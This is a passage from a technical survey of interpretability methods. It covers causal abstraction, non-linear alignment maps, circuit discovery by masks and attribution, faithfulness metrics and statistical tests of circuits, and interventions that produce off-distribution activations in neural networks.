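If Llama stores the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate, finding it would take a non-linear map. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found variables stored in such a form in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They trained these networks to repeat strings of symbols. In the trained networks, a vector's direction identifies a symbol, and the vector's order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues summarise these results in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

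A simplified version with two symbols shows why linear maps struggle. Let A point along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), and give the first position a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1:

| String | Activation |
|---|---|
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

Suppose we want to change the first symbol and keep the second. No linear coordinate r·h depends on the first symbol alone. It is independent of the second only if r has the same projection onto A and B, and then it is independent of the first too. A non-linear map can separate the two symbols by rounding, much as we read off the digits of 1.1.

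The evidence for non-linear storage is weaker in large language models. Some of them arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane containing that circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Still, the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

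In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could write them in a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
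3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic. The third can fail in a language model because its output layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to rank first, although earlier tests suggest that this is rare in practice.

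"Every algorithm" means every algorithm that solves the same task. The algorithm and the network therefore already agree without interventions, and the theorem is about their behavior under interventions. It covers interventions that set a variable to a value it takes on some input, as patching does.

### An example with four inputs

One example is a network that receives two bits and should output "true" only if both are 1. In its hidden layer, unit one holds the answer and unit two holds a number that identifies the input. The output depends only on unit one and is "true" if that unit exceeds 0.5.

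| Input | Activation | Answer | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 1) | false | (1, 1) |
| 01 | (0, 2) | false | (2, 2) |
| 10 | (0, 3) | false | (3, 3) |
| 11 | (1, 4) | true | (4, 4) |

The last column shows what our alignment map does to the four activations. Each new coordinate alone identifies the input, so each also determines every variable an algorithm could compute from the input.

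Now suppose the proposed algorithm stores the first bit as a variable and then checks whether it and the second bit are both 1. We assign the first new coordinate to that variable. Patching from 10 into 01 gives (3, 2), a combination that no input produces. The algorithm takes a first bit of 1 from the source and a second bit of 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". We can choose which activation (3, 2) corresponds to, so we choose an unused one that gives "true", such as (1, 5).

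Of the 12 such combinations, the algorithm predicts "true" for three and "false" for nine. We match each with a different unused activation that gives the predicted answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100% on the 16 pairs, although the network had already computed the answer before the patch. The map itself combines the source's first bit with the base's second bit.

A different algorithm fits just as well. It stores whether the two bits are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and the first bit is 1. For the patch from 10 into 01, it predicts "false" because the source's bits differ. We only have to match (3, 2) with an activation such as (0, 5) instead. The two algorithms predict different outputs for the same intervention, yet each scores 100% with its own map.

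Patching one coordinate of a linear map could not achieve this for the first algorithm. The patch from 10 into 01 would have to raise unit one above 0.5. The patch from 10 into 00 would then raise unit one twice as far and also give "true", where the algorithm predicts "false". A non-linear map can treat each combination separately. It can even be smooth, since a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of points in a plane to any other set of the same size.

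The full proof extends this construction to infinite lists of inputs and to several layers. The map again gives each activation coordinates that uniquely identify it, which is possible because there are more real numbers than items in any list. Patching creates only countably many new combinations. Uncountably many activations produce each answer, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't change the answer, so an unused activation is always available for the next combination. Sutter and colleagues work through the layers in order, using the spare neurons to preserve the values of earlier variables.

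Building such a map requires knowing in advance how the network responds to every activation we use. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others.

### Can gradient descent find such maps?

To find out, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original hierarchical equality experiment, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They compared three kinds of map. One leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best group, and another is the usual rotation. The third is a reversible neural network. In the standard design, each of its layers splits the activation into halves a and b and computes

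a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers a and b, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. Adding layers or widening F and G makes it more flexible.

With rotations, the scores for the equality variables fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original experiment. A researcher would conclude from this drop that the network holds these variables in its early layers and has finished using them by the third. With a ten-layer reversible map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer.

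The reversible map failed on the rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation, so the network did not seem to have lost the information. But in the third layer, the closest activations with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for activations with different answers. The map scored above 0.99 on its training pairs when there were 1,000 of them, but at most 0.55 when there were 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set.

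Sutter and colleagues then tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the algorithm with both equality variables, where guessing would give about 50%. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The theorem does not cover random networks, because they break the fifth assumption. But a patched random network can still score far better than the same network does without a patch. A test pair nearly always combines two different inputs, and the map can send that combination to an activation that yields the right answer, almost regardless of how the network responds to either input alone.

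### Can a language model pass before it learns the task?

The same thing happened in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on picking the right name out of two. The proposed variable was the order of the names, and they patched half of the new coordinates in the middle layer.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the search aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. With random weights, every size reached an IIA of 100%, but the two smallest models scored lower after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training had confined these models' activations to a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to recover. If so, the score depended more on how much of the input the map could recover than on how well the model did the task.

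For the largest model, they repeated the search at different points in training. The model began to perform the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | When IIA was close to 100% |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | At every stage, including before training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
| Linear | Only in the fully trained model, and approximately |

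The linear map's scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, though they were sometimes higher. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formalize this intuition.

They also repeated the experiment on five versions of this model trained from different random starting points. They again found perfect alignments in most cases, but one version never learned the task, and even a flexible map failed on another. They attribute the map's failure to poor training, because they had seen searches where IIA stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped.

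### Why success on new inputs does not settle the matter

Sutter and colleagues computed all these scores on pairs they kept out of training, but in the name task the training and test sentences shared names. When the test used entirely new names, the search found no alignment in the random version of the largest model. In the trained version, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The success with random weights therefore seems to have depended on names seen in training.

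Memorising particular objects cannot explain the result on the equality task. Its objects are random vectors, so the test objects were new, yet flexible maps still scored above 80% in random networks. More likely, the map itself learned to compare the objects, using information about the input that the random network passes on. Testing on new inputs shows whether a general rule is at work, but that rule may be in the map rather than the network.

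Another experiment used networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues had chosen. The input was three pairs of objects. Write P, Q and R for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". Two algorithms always give the same answer:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The first algorithm stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the second stores "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, then froze its weights and searched for both algorithms. With linear maps in that layer, the first algorithm scored about 100% and the second about 75%. In another network, trained on the second algorithm, the first scored about 65%. Reversible non-linear maps almost closed the gap in the first network and gave both algorithms perfect scores in the other.

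A network trained to use one algorithm could also happen to compute the other's variables. But the linear maps distinguished the two algorithms while the reversible maps did not, so a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses.

### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while unrestricted maps can make almost any hypothesis succeed. They recommend linear maps when a researcher has reason to think that the variables are linear.

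That reason has to come from outside the search. If we search only with linear maps, we can't use the results to learn whether networks store variables linearly, because a failed search could mean either that the variable is absent or that the network stores it non-linearly.

Searches restricted to linear maps can also find spurious solutions. In the search for the carry described earlier, a map that could stretch and skew just one plane was flexible enough to fit arbitrary shifts of the answer. *Parasite Features* relates such results to a trade-off between how much a map can express and how well its success identifies what the network does. This trade-off is a matter of degree and applies to linear maps too.

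### Can accuracy be traded against complexity?

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but apply a stricter standard to complicated ones. In the name task, a one-layer map succeeded only after the model had been trained, while an eight-layer map succeeded at any stage of training. The simplest map that reaches a given score may therefore be more informative than the best score of any map.

Researchers who used probes had the same debate, because a powerful classifier can learn a property instead of finding it in the activations. Some limited the classifier's ability to memorise, some reported accuracy alongside complexity, and others measured how short a description of the classifier and its errors could be. Sutter and colleagues note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the debate never produced an agreed answer.

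A penalty on complexity assumes that networks store variables in forms that our chosen maps can express simply. This assumption may fail for the recurrent networks, where rounding separates the two symbols in one step but a reversible map built from smooth functions might need many layers to approximate rounding. The penalty would then count against a variable that the network does store. We would also have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer, and the experiments give no basis for that choice. The comparison between trained and random networks is easier to interpret because it holds the map's complexity fixed. A later section discusses this comparison as a control.

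### Should a representation do more than match behaviour?

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementing a computation is trivial under a loose enough definition. Other philosophers hoped that requiring the right causal structure would solve the problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, the theorem is an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to a definition that already includes causes.

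They respond by accepting that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists. We can use the map to work out how to change the network to get the effects that the algorithm predicts, and they think a basic notion of implementation needs nothing more. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

They add that the required maps are hard to find, and that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity but not of most of the others that Sutter and colleagues tested, so the difficulty of the search offers limited protection against spurious solutions.

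Explanations often refer to representations. For Geiger and colleagues, a part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the equality task, a part that represents "the right pair is equal" should normally vary with whether the pair matches and help determine the answer. It should also be able to take the wrong value and so lead to a wrong answer.

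The last criterion limits how closely we should fit the algorithm to the network. Suppose a network wrongly treats one unequal pair as equal. We could match the network exactly by adding this exception to the algorithm, but then we could no longer count the network's answer as a mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

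These criteria alone do not exclude contrived maps. In the two-bit example, the first new coordinate carries information about the first bit, and changing it changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Whether the network "uses" that information depends on whether effects under intervention count as use. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with the inventors of distributed alignment search (DAS) about this.

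Geiger and colleagues therefore put more weight on prediction. A good explanation should let us predict what a system will do with new inputs, and perhaps after further training. If a child compares shapes and faces by first judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we expect the same method to work when arrows replace the faces. A map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find causal variables and could then predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as ones with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

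This test is more demanding than holding out some of the same kind of data, and the experiment with new names shows that it can expose a contrived map. Researchers have to decide which new inputs belong to the same task, and Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restrictions on maps may differ between systems and tasks. But prediction alone cannot show that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes, since the suspect direction in the three-unit network also passes this test on every new input.

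## Are whole circuits found by optimisation more trustworthy?

Each search described so far targeted one place in a network. Most proposed algorithms have several steps, so a researcher could look for one variable in an early layer and a second, computed from it, in a later layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly performs the whole task. A false explanation with many parts can fail in more places, but the search also has more to adjust.

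### Two directions in different layers

Sutter and colleagues say that their results extend easily to algorithms with more variables, but in their experiments they patch only one place at a time. There is an argument that linking directions across layers excludes spurious ones, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Suppose a researcher fits a direction v₁ in an early layer and a direction v₂ in a later one, optimising each only for its effect on the output. Whether v₁ passes doesn't depend on v₂, so the second search only adds another chance of finding a spurious direction. If each layer had an independent 30% chance of yielding a spurious direction, a search of five layers would find at least one 83% of the time.

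The researcher could instead require that v₁ predict v₂ when nobody intervenes. For every pair of inputs,

v₂·(source₂ − base₂) = g v₁·(source₁ − base₁)

The subscripts on source and base mark the layer, and g is a single number shared by all pairs. The link adds one number to fit and one equation for every pair. A direction fitted on its own doesn't have to satisfy these equations, because its loss depends only on patched runs.

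Such a link could expose the spurious solution that made gender control verb number. Suppose v₂ is the direction that controls verbs in ordinary sentences. All the subjects in that experiment were singular, so the activation along v₂ should hardly differ between masculine and feminine subjects, and a gender direction could not predict it.

But the link can hold by accident. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, v₂ and gv₁ together contain 1,536 numbers. Using 200 pairs of inputs gives only 200 equations, which leaves at least 1,336 dimensions of solutions. The researcher therefore has to test the link on new inputs, where accidental solutions should fail.

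Testing on new inputs doesn't help if both directions depend on the same variable. In the three-unit network, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 is x/√2 and the output is x. If we treat the output as the later site, the link holds perfectly with g = √2. But in an ordinary run, all the variation in the output comes from unit three, and units one and two contribute nothing. A stricter link would require the variation to reach the later site through the components that contain v₁. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would fail this requirement, since that MLP normally sends the name mover heads almost no signal about the order of the names.

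Even the stricter link can miss parasites in the residual stream, which carries both gender and verb number from layer to layer. A search that can read along one direction and write along another could fit one parasite in layer 4 and a similar one in layer 10. Both would read gender, and gender information really does pass from layer 4 to layer 10.

A longer chain adds one link for each extra direction. If a spurious direction had an independent 20% chance of satisfying each link, only about one false chain in 600 would satisfy four. But the chances aren't independent when later layers inherit the same features, so counting links overstates the evidence. The argument for chains works only if evidence from outside the search establishes at least one of the directions, and if the inputs include cases where that direction should follow the proposed variable only if the hypothesis is true. The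 stricter link also requires meaningful boundaries between components.

### How does gradient descent find a circuit?

Researchers usually treat attention heads and MLPs as the components of a circuit. An edge connects two components when one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. To run the circuit alone, researchers keep the signals on its edges and replace those on all other edges, often with signals from a different prompt.

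A graph with 1,000 edges contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. Gradient descent cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice, so mask methods give each edge a number m between 0 and 1 and compute

signal on the edge = m × (signal in this run) + (1 − m) × (replacement signal)

A typical loss is

(distance between the masked network's output and the full network's output) + λ × (sum of all the m)

The first term preserves the behaviour and the second removes edges, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher keeps the edges whose m is above a threshold and removes the rest. This rounding can change the output, because during training components receive blends of signals that neither the full network nor the final circuit produces. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem with the soft boundaries in Boundless DAS.

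Other methods find circuits without training a mask. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) greedily removes edges one at a time if patching them has little effect. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the highest-scoring ones. These estimates treat each edge largely on its own, whereas mask training adjusts all the edges together. Mask training can therefore find edges that matter only in combination, but it can also find combinations that work only when the rest of the network is removed.

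Attribution and mask methods were the best at locating circuits in the *MIB* benchmark. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size on four tasks in pretrained language models. Circuits from learned masks agreed with the full model on 86% of new prompts when the task was choosing the right name, compared with 98% for the better of two attribution methods. Their agreement was only 33% when the task was completing acronyms, while every other method reached at least 83%. Learned masks did slightly better than the other methods on the remaining two tasks. The mask search had at most 300 training updates, which may explain some of its failures.

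A mask can only keep or remove existing edges, so it cannot build a direction such as (a + b)/√2, the construction behind the spurious directions in MLPs. It can still change what the network computes. If two components normally cancel and the mask removes one, the other has an effect that it doesn't have in the full network.

### Can choosing connections create a mechanism?

Research on image classifiers has shown that choosing which connections to keep can be a form of training. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues found masks, which they called supermasks, that made networks with random weights classify images far better than chance. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues found a part of a large random network that matched a smaller, trained network on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Both groups left the weights unchanged, so the networks learned only through the choice of connections.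 A subnetwork that performs a task therefore may not be a mechanism that the full network uses.

These masks selected from millions of individual weights. A circuit search usually has far fewer edges to choose from, which limits what it can create. With 1,000 edges, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different circuits. A task of 1,020 unrelated yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰²⁰ possible patterns of answers, so masks could produce at most about one in a million of them. If a circuit got every answer right, it would be hard to attribute that to the mask alone.

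Real prompts, however, are often related to one another. A thousand sentences from one template may test little more than a single rule, and a mask that implements that rule produces the right answer for all of them. The risk of finding a spurious circuit also grows when researchers divide the network more finely, into neurons or single weights, because there are then more possible masks.

### How many explanations fit a small network?

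In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check candidates exhaustively instead of relying on gradient descent. If several explanations pass, the fault therefore lies with the tests rather than the search.

Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

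One method started with the circuit. It ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that made no errors. It then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neuron's activations. The other method started with an algorithm, written as a logical formula, and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables under patching, with an IIA of 100%.

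| What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit | 536 on average |
| Algorithms with a perfect IIA | 2 of the 2 tested |
| Minimal ways to match these algorithms to neurons | 159 |

It is not surprising that so many circuits passed. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep or remove them. The task has only four combinations of inputs, so there are only 16 ways to assign true or false to them. Many different subnetworks must therefore give the same answers.

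Méloux and colleagues then increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. The interpretation counts are also underestimates, because they include only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

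Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. Each gate still had only four input combinations, so the test of each circuit was no harder. Méloux and colleagues had expected the fall because a network that computes more gates should use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare for alternative explanations.

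They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. They even found several explanations in untrained random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these explanations cannot describe anything the network learned.

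These results don't show how often a gradient search in a language model finds a false circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks and tasks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why.

### Several true descriptions or a false one?

Having many explanations is not the same as having many false ones. In another network that computed "exclusive or", Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found that four had a perfect match. Two of them were

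(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

The matches for these two formulas use the same neurons. Where one formula has "A or B", the other has "not (A or B)", so they differ only in which activations count as "true". They are one explanation written in two ways, although the count includes both.

Explanations that point to different neurons can also both be true. In the earlier example of a network that computes x − x + x, a circuit with either positive copy correctly describes a pathway that can produce the output. A researcher would be wrong to claim that the full network relies on only one pathway, or that a pathway carries the variable when it normally carries nothing.

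Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar situation in language models. The models had to copy a token that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers divided tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and used ACDC to find circuits for each band and for a mixed control. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

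The circuits for different token-frequency bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same computation for common and rare tokens, and that each optimisation run finds one of several interchangeable circuits.

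They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Here the same tests did find two different mechanisms, so the tests can detect real differences. They could still have missed very small differences, or differences inside a component. Unlike the spurious directions in MLPs, these circuits seem to partly describe something the model really does.

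### What should replace the removed parts?

Whichever method finds a circuit, researchers usually judge it by a faithfulness score. One common version, used in *MIB*, is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is typically the logit difference between two answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model. But the result depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit.

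Geng and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score based on output probabilities ranks the worse of two circuits higher. They swapped some parts of published circuits for others and compared pairs of equal size. They judged a circuit better if it gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts, with signals from other prompts replacing the removed ones. For the task of completing a year range, they counted valid years instead.

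| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| Completing a year range | 4% | 6% | 53% |
| Completing Python documentation | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| Completing acronyms | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The percentages show how often the worse circuit got the better score. With zeros as replacements, the score for year ranges was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit.

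The errors in the first column are usually small. Only 12% of them meant choosing a circuit that was worse by five percentage points or more, compared with 65% of the errors with zeros. Some disagreement is inevitable, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer when two options are nearly tied. The measure used to decide which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it is only indirect evidence of how the full model works.

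The problem also affected circuits found by automated searches. When the score used signals from other prompts, it ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13% of pairs from learned masks and in up to 24% of pairs from the other methods. When it used zeros, it misranked 43% of the pairs from learned masks, and each error lowered agreement by 12 points on average. Zeros are a poor choice for a mask search because the search will optimise for a high score even when a worse circuit scores higher.

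Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the circuit's altered surroundings. They took 100 errors that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full model's signals around both circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so to judge this evidence we would also need to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

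The faithfulness score also depends on how we average over prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit has 4 and 0.2, and the empty circuit has 0 on both. The circuit's faithfulness is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, which averages to 1.5. If we add up the logit differences before dividing, we get 4.2/4.1, or 1.02. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats the large errors on prompts like the second as an artefact of the metric, not a major defect of the circuit.

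Bayat Makou and colleagues found another way that scores can be inflated. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The score then mostly reflects a much larger circuit than the one given as the explanation.

### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

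A high score means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They defined three strict ones:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
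- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from explicit instructions, so the correct circuits were known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
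| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year range | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for year ranges, with little loss of faithfulness. A pass in this table means only that the test found no significant violation. A circuit could pass because the test had too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real violations.

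Their two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit should be more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. The circuits for names and year ranges passed even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model. To pass the partial necessity test, removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the network, and all but the Python documentation circuit passed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole network.

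The necessity results also depend on what replaces the removed signals. When the replacements were signals from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit for names or for year ranges. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

Later work applies similar checks to circuits found by automated search. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to find circuits and treats high faithfulness as a possible artefact of the reward. It therefore checks whether a circuit contains the parts people had already identified, whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. The strongest check is the comparison with earlier human analysis, but it works only on tasks someone has already explained.

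When a search has optimised a circuit for faithfulness, beating random circuits is weak evidence, because the random circuits were not optimised. Removing the circuit is a better test if the search was trained only to make the circuit sufficient. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports this test for circuits that explain answers to single questions. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the rest of the network scored only 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as random circuits. Failing the test does not prove that a circuit is false, since the rest of the network may contain a second copy of the mechanism.

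A circuit can also score well on the prompts used to find it and fail on a variant of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one variant, applies them to another, and compares each with the circuit found directly on the new variant. It first measures how much a circuit's score varies when the same test prompts are resampled, to decide whether a shortfall is real. A circuit that fails on the new variant may still describe the original one correctly, but it doesn't explain the task as a whole.

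### When does more structure help?

Each optional edge doubles the number of possible circuits, and a test that rejects half of the false ones offsets only one such edge. A search with 100 more optional edges therefore needs 100 more independent tests of this kind to keep the expected number of surviving false circuits the same. More prompts from the same template or a second faithfulness score rarely provide such tests. Geng and colleagues found thousands of comparisons in which the worse circuit did better on all three scores.

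A circuit's extra structure reduces the risk of a spurious solution when it leads to predictions that the search did not fit. If the circuit includes a link between two components, a researcher can check whether the second varies with the first in ordinary runs and whether that variation travels through the proposed connection. If the search fits both components to the output and nobody checks the link, the extra structure only adds another possible source of error.

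Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, in which an explanation accounts for every part of the network and gives a causal reason for each part it omits. This would catch a circuit that works only because the mask removed an opposing component, since the researcher would have to explain why that component doesn't matter. But a large language model has far too many parts for anyone to check every combination, so for now researchers can apply this standard fully only to very small networks.

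## Does the intervention put the network in states it never reaches?

Running a circuit alone changes the signals around it, and a patch has a similar but smaller effect. A patched activation combines coordinates from two inputs, so it may be one that no input produces, as in the three-unit network. If so, we may learn little about ordinary runs from the network's response to it.

### Normal values in an abnormal combination

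Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Patching the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1). Each coordinate value occurs in ordinary runs, but the point is about 1.41 from the origin, outside the disc.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc like this one and prove a more general result. Patching between ordinary activations is guaranteed to produce ordinary activations only if every combination of the coordinates' values is also ordinary. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. DAS can rotate the axes, but the box would still have to line up with them. We should therefore expect some patches to leave the ordinary region, though the theorem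 doesn't establish how many or how far.

### How far do common interventions depart?

Grant and colleagues tested three methods in language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and they tried it in every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The second replaces an activation in layer 25 of that model with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction. The third is Boundless DAS, which they applied to Alpaca in the price-range experiment.

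Their main measure was the earth mover's distance (EMD), roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to coincide with those in another. They measured the EMD between ordinary activations and the altered ones and, as a baseline, between ordinary activations and the ones that the intervention was meant to reproduce. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the ordinary ones than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

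### When is a departure harmless?

Write f for the rest of the network and v for the departure, meaning the part of a patched activation that takes it away from normal ones. Grant and colleagues consider v harmless to many claims if

f(h + v) = f(h)

for every activation h under study. This covers the null space of the next weight matrix, along with anything that later layers ignore for other reasons.

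For example, later layers might respond only to the sign of a coordinate, while its size rises and falls with some other variable. Patching that coordinate between two inputs with the same sign creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. If v leaves the final answer unchanged but alters an intermediate layer, it could still mislead someone studying that layer.

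### Hidden pathways and dormant behaviour

Grant and colleagues call other departures pernicious. One kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for ordinary inputs of the kind under study but affects the output after an intervention. The dormant direction in GPT-2 small's MLP fits this description.

Their worked example is a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and otherwise to class B. The units are

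unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B activation should turn B into A.

| Input | Activation h | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
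| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for all four ordinary inputs.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the altered activation onto the line segment between the two A activations. The first altered activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the sum falls to zero, and they conclude that the intervention worked only because of the departure from normal activations. But the second projects to the same point and also stops working, although its hidden units exactly matched those of an ordinary A input. The projected point is not a normal activation either, since it lies halfway between the two that occur. So in this example the check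 can't distinguish the hidden pathway from the normal one.

A hidden pathway need not involve any unusual value. In another of their examples, the output is

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

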